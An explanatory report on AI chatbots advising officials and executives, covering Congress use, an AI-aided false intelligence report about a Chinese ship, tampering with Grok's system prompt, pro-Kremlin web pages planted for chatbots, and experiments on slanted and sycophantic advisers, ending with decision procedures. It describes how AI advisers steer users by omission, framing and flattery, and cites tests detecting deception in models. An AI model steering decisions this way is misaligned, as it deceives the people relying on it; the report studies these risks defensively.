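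Private companies don't have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so evidence about executives comes mainly from surveys. In 2025, the software company SAP commissioned a survey of 300 senior executives at large American companies. Of these, 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what an AI told them, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells AI to businesses, and executives may act differently from their survey answers when a deal is at stake.

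### Use in Congress

Members of the US Congress and their staff use chatbots much more widely. Both chambers have cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are now in use.

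Some members of Congress use chatbots themselves. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about public health insurance on long drives across Alabama, and while working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up homes. But staff do most of the work, using AI to sort constituents' mail, write speeches and draft amendments.

One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. This may matter more than help with a speech, because the choice of witnesses determines which arguments the members hear. A chatbot that tended to suggest people from well-known companies could bias a hearing without making any false statement.

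House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot or letting one finalise legislation. Most of the staff interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for almost everything, including research and writing legislation. She uses it for much of the work that an aide or a friendly lobbyist might otherwise do.

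### A false report about a Chinese ship

The most dangerous reported case began with a military analyst. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that the intelligence report was false and that the military had used AI to produce it.

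Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises an account from CNN's sources, in which an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

Four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start, after looking at the report more closely and discovering that AI had helped to produce it.

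Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and don't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

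Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone planted the error, but a false claim planted by an adversary could have spread the same way. It would have needed to mislead only one analyst, because the standard format gave later readers no reason to doubt it.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose the culture secretary wants to know whether a newspaper merger would narrow the range of political views available to readers. She mentions this to an aide, who types a question into the department's chatbot. The software adds the operator's instructions and perhaps some web pages, and the model produces an answer. The aide condenses the answer into two lines of a briefing. Someone can influence the result at each step.

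The first influence on a chatbot's answer is the minister's wording. Asking "How would this merger protect struggling titles?" invites a list of benefits, while asking "What would readers lose?" invites a list of harms, and a chatbot could answer both truthfully. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react, so an accurate answer did not have to mention the legality of the operation or the risk to American troops.

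Lee consulted Gemini when he already had a position to defend. A leader in that situation can rephrase a question until the answer suits him, and the public sees only the answer he chooses to quote. If each attempt has a 40% chance of producing a supportive answer, independently of the others, three attempts give a 78% chance of at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar questions tend to get similar answers.

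An aide can change the meaning of a leader's question when typing it and of the AI's answer when summarising it, even without intending to. For example, an aide who thinks a minister favours a merger may save time by asking only for arguments in support of it.

In the summer of 2026 an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, pasted a chatbot's text into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. He left in a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The mistake was embarrassing, but it showed readers where the text came from. The analyst who used AI to format the report on the Chinese ship removed such clues.

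The operator, which runs the chatbot and usually writes its system prompt, can affect every answer. The House's Copilot, for example, refuses to criticise parties or politicians. Such a rule may come from the system prompt, from training or from a separate filter, and an aide who gets the refusal can't tell which. But she can at least see the refusal, whereas she might not notice a slanted answer.

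The best-documented problems with a chatbot's instructions involve xAI, which develops Grok and runs it on X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

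In July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed a faulty software update. It said that for 16 hours old code had given Grok instructions that made it mirror the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

These explanations all came from the company, and outsiders could not verify who had made the changes or why. But they show that one employee or one bad update could alter what a widely used chatbot told millions of people. Users noticed quickly because Grok was posting in public and the replies were bizarre. If someone told a ministry's private chatbot to prefer one company's market figures, the answers would look normal and few people would see them. Published prompts help outsiders check the public version of Grok, but they do not show what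 instructions a government version has.

If a chatbot searches the web, outsiders can influence its answers by publishing pages for it to find. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, published millions of articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

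*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a much smaller problem. Only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The paper concluded that chatbots mostly cite such sites when reputable ones have not covered a subject. NewsGuard had asked specifically about claims that the network was spreading, which may explain much of the difference. The lower figure should not reassure a minister who asks about a small company or an obscure technical standard, because the chatbot may find very few reputable pages on it.

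Developers influence a model's answers through training. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told a Swedish newspaper that AI has no political opinion of its own but rephrases views built in through its training, according to Euronews. She was commenting on Kristersson's use of AI, not reporting a case of manipulation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre was judging a foreign competitor of American companies, so independent tests would make the finding more convincing.

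A developer can also slant a model's answers by accident. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, nobody had told the model to do this; it had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company then changed the prompt to discourage such searches.

### Many offices and a few products

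A handful of companies supply most of these tools. The US government has approved Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama for certain functions, according to Adevărul. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel have used a single platform, GenAI.mil. Tools with different names may also be closely related. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official describes the internal tools of military and intelligence analysts as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

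Agreement between offices is weaker evidence when they use the same tools. Suppose three agencies check a false claim, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming it. If their errors are independent, all three will confirm it in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they put the same question to the same model and always get the same answer, all three will confirm it in 1 of 10.

Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose a fault in the shared model misleads all three agencies in 5% of cases, and independent errors make up the rest of each agency's 10% error rate. All three will then be wrong in about one case in 20, 50 times as often as if their errors were independent. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that gives a similar warning about the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. A president who hears the same conclusion from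 all of them may mistake a single opinion for several independent ones.

The points at which someone could capture an adviser, meaning gain control over what it tells its users, differ in how many offices they affect and who could notice:

| Who influences the answer | Offices affected | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through training | All that use the model, under any product name | Researchers who test the public version |
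| Operator, through the system prompt | All that use that version | The public if it posts openly, otherwise only its users |
| Outsider, through web pages | Any that ask a similar question with web search on | A reader who opens the cited pages |
| Aide, through wording or a summary | One | A colleague who sees the original question and answer |
| Leader, through framing | One | An adviser who asks the opposite question |

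A narrow slant is also harder to detect, because fewer people have a chance to spot it. When a slant affects everyone, many users can notice it, as Grok's did in 2025. A careful manipulator would therefore limit the slant to, for example, one merger or the accounts of one ministry, and tests of the public chatbot would probably miss it.

Comparing answers with a second company's chatbot could expose a slant in the first chatbot's training or system prompt. It would help much less against a planted web page, because both chatbots may find the page and repeat its false figure.

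## How an AI adviser can steer a decision

A chatbot can mislead a minister or an executive using only true statements. It can choose which facts to include, which to put first and what to compare them with, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the slant. Experiments show that slanted advice changes ordinary people's choices, often without their noticing. There is much less evidence about people who make important decisions for a living.

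### Two briefings on the same plant

Suppose the chief executive of a manufacturer asks an AI adviser whether to close one of the company's plants, and mentions that she leans towards closing it. The plant employs 600 of the company's 4,000 staff. It lost £12 million two years ago, £8 million last year and £3 million this year. Closing it would cost £50 million. The finance department expects the closure to save between £25 million and £70 million over ten years, most likely about £45 million. A rival has asked about buying the plant.

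On the most likely figures, closing the plant would lose £5 million. The adviser could still make a good case for it using only true sentences:

| Technique | Balanced briefing | Slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The annual loss has fallen from £12 million to £3 million in two years." | "The plant has lost money three years in a row." |
| Ordering | Puts the £50 million cost next to the expected savings | Opens with the losses and leaves the £50 million to the last page |
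| Framing | "Closure would end 600 jobs, 15% of the total." | "Closure would leave 85% of jobs in place." |
| Anchoring | "Savings would probably be about £45 million, but could be anywhere from £25 million to £70 million." | "Savings could reach £70 million." |
| Narrow options | Compares closing the plant with selling it and keeping it | "Closing in March would cost less than closing in September." |
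| Agreement | "The best argument against closing is that the losses are shrinking." | "As you suspected, the plant is still losing money." |

Omission is probably the hardest of these to spot, because the chief executive has to think of a fact the briefing leaves out. Ordering matters most when she is busy, or when an aide condenses the briefing and keeps only the first page. She can undo the framing by subtracting, if she thinks to. The comparison of March with September is subtler, since she may spend the whole meeting on the date and never discuss the buyer.

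Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave her about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one gave about five. The £70 million in the slanted briefing is relevant to the decision, so the chief executive has more reason to let it influence her.

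Every briefing leaves out most of what its author knows, so an omission doesn't prove bad intent. It is more suspicious if the missing fact could have changed the decision, such as the fact that losses were shrinking at a plant being considered for closure. Even then, the AI may have summarised badly. But if twenty briefings on different plants all leave out the facts that favour keeping the plant open, accident is much less likely.

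### Weight on advice

Psychologists measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate by how far a person moves towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the chief executive first estimates the savings at £40 million. She then reads the adviser's estimate of £70 million and settles on £52 million. Her weight on advice is (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30, or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

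She gave her own estimate more weight than the adviser's, but her decision still reversed because the savings now appear to exceed the £50 million cost. If the adviser had given the most likely figure of £45 million, the same weighting would have raised her estimate only to £42 million. A manipulator who can choose the number therefore doesn't need her full trust if the decision is close.

The weight she gives the advice may also depend on whether she thinks it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph and then showed them advice. Participants gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. With those weights, her final estimates for the plant would be £53.5 million and £49 million, one above the cost and one below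 it.

The same researchers also tested national security professionals who worked for the US government. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and because the advice was good, this made their forecasts less accurate. The same caution would have protected them from a slanted adviser.

The measure misses two kinds of influence. If the chief executive sees the £70 million before she makes her own estimate, she might start at £60 million and finish at £64 million. Her measured weight would again be 0.4, but calculated from the £40 million she would have chosen alone, it would be 24/30, or 0.8. If the adviser instead repeats her £40 million back to her, the formula divides by zero, even though the advice may have made her more certain of the figure and less likely to check it.

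### Choices made with a slanted adviser

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something close to an official decision. They asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide leftover money among four services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to favour liberal or conservative positions. The participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when they belonged to the other party:

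| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

The figures are average changes in each service's share of the budget, and only the last one is small enough to be due to chance. If the budget had been £100 million, the Democrats would have cut education by £5.7 million after a conversation of typically about five messages.

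The slanted and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. They differed mainly in framing. The conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one wrote about a fairer society.

In a separate task on little-known political topics, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support. An adviser may therefore have a slant that nobody requested, and a comparison with a "neutral" model can hide it. The budget was imaginary, though, and the participants had no voters or finance officers to answer to, so a real mayor would probably stick more firmly to her first proposal.

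Aides also use AI to write, which can influence them in a different way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and argued for one side.

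People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Laziness explains only part of the effect, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant influenced even those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post. An aide who drafts a recommendation with a slanted assistant might come to believe it, and would then defend it sincerely to the minister.

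In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose among four options in imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. One option was clearly best. Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to an AI with a hidden aim that would harm the user, and then rated the options again.

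One version of the AI tried to help, a second had instructions to push a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics. In the personal problems, 12.8% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the helpful version, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. In the purchases, about 60% shifted with each of the manipulative versions. For the helpful version, the paper gives 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its summary, but the gap is large either way.

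The list of tactics therefore added almost nothing to the number of harmful choices. Someone with no knowledge of psychology may be able to slant an adviser just by giving it a goal. The AI also seldom lied. When it had the list, it invented information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases. It far more often evoked pleasant feelings or diverted attention from the better product. Most participants called the manipulative versions helpful.

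These researchers gave the AI its aim. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 11 models in simulated scenarios for deception and other ways of pursuing their own aims, and detected such behaviour at rates from 14% to 73%.

### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, can steer a decision without anyone planning it, because training on users' ratings can reward agreement and flattery.

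In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

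*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found something similar in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased.

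The one-sided selection of facts changed people's attitudes, while the warm tone mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Telling an AI to stop flattering the minister might therefore make its briefings less pleasant but just as one-sided.

People in the writing experiment were also less likely to notice a slant they shared. Only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. The chief executive who already wants to close the plant is therefore a poor judge of whether her briefing is fair. A manipulator who also wants it closed, and knows her view, could rely on the adviser's sycophancy to reinforce it.

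Neither sycophancy study tested officials or executives. Leaders may be more suspicious of flattery than most people because they are more used to it, but they also have more people around them who hesitate to disagree. An AI that takes their side could remove one of the few sources of doubt they have left.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to trust it.

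Both errors have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which three people died. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the deaths, as did the organisation's habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

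A good record can make automation bias worse. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an official checks half the answers from an adviser that is right 80% of the time, but only one in 20 from an adviser that is right 99% of the time. If she catches every error in the answers she checks, then in every 1,000 answers she will miss about 100 accidental errors from the first adviser and about 10 from the second.

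She is better off with the second adviser as long as its errors are accidental. But if someone plants a false claim in its answers, there is a 95% chance that she will miss it, compared with 50% for the first adviser. An adviser's accuracy on routine questions is therefore little evidence that she can trust it on a question that somebody has a reason to influence.

Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

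People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These figures include sensible changes, so they measure how often people relied on the AI, not how often following it led to a mistake.

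### Executives and officer cadets

Most of these experiments used members of the public. *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an exception, in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), they saw a chart of the recent price and privately predicted what it would be a month later. Some then discussed the question with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT.

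The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Nobody had told ChatGPT to promote Nvidia, so the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can push experienced people in one direction by accident.

The result on accuracy is weaker than the number of executives suggests, because they were all forecasting the price of the same share. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the optimists would have looked more accurate. The rise in optimism and confidence doesn't depend on what the price did. That rise would matter in a boardroom, because a chief executive who feels sure of a forecast is less likely to ask for another.

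Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. This difference in description had almost no effect on the comparison group.

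The researchers think West Point's training may have helped, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who did about as well as if they were guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which chatbots became common, so comparing them can't establish what caused the difference. And the cadets were judging pictures of aircraft, where they could often see the right answer for themselves, whereas a minister reading about a merger can't check the answer by looking at a picture.

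### Whether warnings and knowledge of AI help

Noticing a chatbot's slant may not be enough to resist it. In the budget experiment, 54% of people given a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot influenced them less than those who didn't. About 100 people noticed the bias, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from noticing. Some participants may also have noticed it only after it had changed their minds.

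Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed somewhat less affected, at least on some questions. This is weak evidence that training helps, because they rated their own knowledge and may have differed from the others in many ways. In the aircraft task, however, people with a moderate AI background relied on AI more than beginners did, so an hour's introduction to chatbots could conceivably make a minister's staff more trusting.

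Specific warnings have worked better. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, labels that named the AI's tactics and hidden incentives, and highlighted the manipulative phrase in a reply, greatly reduced its influence. Participants in the budget experiment had far less help, which may be why recognising the bias seemed to help in Smith's experiment but not in theirs.

Even so, about 40% of the replies from people who saw the labels showed no resistance. The labels also lowered people's trust in the AI's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. An official might likewise say she distrusts a chatbot and still use its list of options.

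The larger problem is producing the labels without knowing the manipulator's plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it hardly agreed with two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Those tactics were mostly emotional or social pressure, which can be highlighted in the text. The slanted plant briefing would be even harder to label, because the adviser left out the most important fact.

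## Decision procedures for leadership teams that use AI advice

A leadership team usually can't tell in advance whether its AI adviser will leave out a fact, flatter the chief executive or repeat a figure that an outsider planted, so it needs procedures that help prevent many kinds of error at once. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such procedures decision hygiene and compare them to hand-washing, which prevents infections even when nobody knows which germs are present.

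The book is about unwanted variation in human judgement, not about manipulation. But many of the same habits also get in a manipulator's way, and a team could combine them into eight steps:

| Step | Influence it blocks | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the decision by its stakes and reversibility | Attempts to pass off a large commitment as routine | Someone splits it into small requests, each below the threshold |
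| 2. Record each member's judgement before anyone sees AI output | Anchoring on the adviser's figure | Members have already read a briefing that an aide wrote with AI |
| 3. Split the question into separate assessments | A good story that affects every part of the decision | The list leaves out an option or a cost |
| 4. Ask for the opposite case, and don't reveal the leader's preference | Sycophancy and leading questions | The slant comes from training or the system prompt, so it survives the rewording |
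| 5. Check decisive facts at their source | Invented figures and planted web pages | The briefing omits the decisive fact, so nobody checks it |
| 6. Hear a dissenter who has access to the evidence | Omission and early agreement | The dissenter is playing a part, or has read only the same briefing |
| 7. Record prompts, answers and reasons | Rewording a question until the answer suits | Staff use private accounts, or nobody reads the records |
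| 8. Wait before acting, where time allows | Pressure to hurry | The manipulator wanted a delay |

### Which decisions need all eight steps

A team that applied the full procedure to every decision would soon abandon it. A software trial that the company can cancel next month may need only a quick check of the price, but closing a plant or boarding a foreign ship deserves as many of the steps as time permits.

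Someone other than the proposer should classify the decision, preferably before reading an AI summary that could make it look smaller than it is. That person should also add up related requests. If directors see only contracts above £100,000, ten contracts of £90,000 with one supplier will commit the company to £900,000 without their knowledge.

### First judgements, before the AI's answer

Each member then privately writes down an answer, with a number where possible. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient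 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient:

| Condition | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

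When the AI was wrong, 64% of people followed its suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% of those in the forcing conditions. Forcing helped, but people would still have done much better on those questions without AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

People also tended to dislike the versions that protected them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. A version that made them examine the assumptions in the AI's plan reduced overreliance the most, but participants thought a "what if" version was more helpful. A chief executive who asks her team which procedure they prefer may therefore choose a weak one.

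Writing down a first answer does not stop people from abandoning it. According to Çelebi, the executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price had all made a private forecast first, but this did not protect them. The record is more useful if the team uses it, for example by asking anyone who changes an estimate which fact changed it. Members should also write their answers before they hear each other's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) warns that when people give opinions in sequence, the early ones can lock a group into the wrong choice.

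### Why a shared adviser weakens a group

Averaging several people's estimates works because some guess too high and others too low. It works less well if they all tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose n people each have a typical error of σ (the standard deviation of their errors), and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is:

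error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

For five people with an error of 10, this gives 4.5 if their errors are independent and 8.2 if the correlation is 0.6. Adding more people then helps very little:

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. If an adviser has pushed all five estimates up by 6, the average will also be 6 too high, as it would be with 5,000 people.

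When members of a leadership team consult the same AI adviser, each member's estimate can become more accurate while the team's average becomes less accurate. Suppose five directors and an AI adviser have independent errors of 10. If each director moves 55% of the way to the adviser's figure, the correlation between the directors' errors rises to 0.6. Each director's error falls from 10 to 7.1, but the error of their average rises from 4.5 to 5.9. If the directors instead kept their first estimates and averaged them with the adviser's as a sixth, the error would be 4.1.

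The difference is larger when someone has tampered with the advice. If the adviser's figure is 20 too high, the directors who move towards it raise their average by 11. Counting the adviser's figure as one estimate in six would raise it by only 3.3.

People also make the same errors as each other without AI. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants without AI were right 77.8% of the time alone and 82.1% of the time in groups of three. If their errors had been independent, the groups would have been right 87.4% of the time. Participants who practised with AI and then worked without it did better both alone and in groups, so a team can probably learn from AI without its members coming to think alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that AI models' biases affect a crowd only if people absorb them.

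### Why a second model may not be independent

Asking a second company's chatbot may reveal a slant that one operator added, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

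Models from the same company had more errors in common. Accurate models also had more errors in common than weak ones, even when different companies made them, so a board that buys the two best products may get the same wrong answer from both. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake.

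*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on one of these they all gave the same wrong answer. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agreement above 33% doesn't prove that the models copied a flaw from each other. The questions were also more like exam questions than boardroom problems.

Several models can still be better than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people who consulted three AIs made more accurate decisions in most cases, whether or not the AIs agreed. With five, a near-even split left people uncertain and undermined their decisions. A team could reasonably investigate further when models disagree, but it should not take their agreement as proof that the advice is right.

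### Separate assessments

Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo developed the idea of separate judgements into a method for boards called the mediating assessments protocol. It came from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Army interviewers had been forming an overall impression of each recruit, which predicted performance badly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive judgement was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits.

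For an acquisition, the team that investigates the target ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter alone supports or weighs against the deal. Directors consider each rating separately and then all of them side by side before they discuss the deal as a whole and vote. They don't need to add up the ratings, and a single disastrous fact, such as accounting fraud, can end the process early.

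This makes an impressive opening page less likely to affect how directors read the chapter on costs. But if one AI system drafts every chapter, it can slant them all the same way, so different people should prepare the chapters from different documents where possible.

Evidence that the method works in firms is limited. Dozens of studies support structured job interviews, but for company strategy the MIT Sloan Management Review article reports on only one unnamed venture capital firm, whose members said the method saved time and improved several investments. Measuring the effect will take years, according to the article. *The case for behavioral strategy* (Lovallo and Sibony, 2010) used executives' reports of past decisions and found that the quality of the process explained six times as much of the variation in outcomes as the amount and detail of the analysis. Good process included discussing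 views that contradicted the senior leader's. However, executives who remember a decision as successful may also remember the process as better than it was, and this paper comes from McKinsey, which sells advice on decision-making.

Splitting the question also lets a team decide which parts to give to AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better at the task. For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

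Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

A board may therefore benefit from letting AI compare 400 supplier contracts while judging for itself whether its managers could carry out a closure. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most leaders used chatbots, and only three divided the work this way. The experiments also measured accuracy with AI that was not deceptive. If a board hands over a whole assessment because the AI is usually better at it, nobody is left to notice when someone has slanted the answer.

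### Neutral questions and decisive facts

Telling a chatbot not to flatter is an unreliable way to get a balanced answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes in which the user was one of the parties. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strongly favoured the user whatever the instructions were. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user instead. Telling the models to ignore which party was the user did not remove the bias either.

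It is safer to withhold the information from the system. An aide who doesn't know what the chief executive wants can write the question, call the two sides Company A and Company B, and use an account with no memory of the chief executive's earlier chats. The aide should ask for the best case for each option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Miller, in which a system gives evidence for and against every option and recommends none. A biased system could still argue one side weakly, so someone who really supports that side should read the case for it.

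The team next looks for decisive facts, meaning those that would change the decision if they were wrong. If closing a plant would cost £50 million and probably save £45 million, both numbers are decisive. The team checks each one at its source, such as the contract, the accounts or the original survey, rather than in another article that repeats it. In an experiment by Kim and others that the same paper describes, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, though such a list helps only if someone opens the sources.

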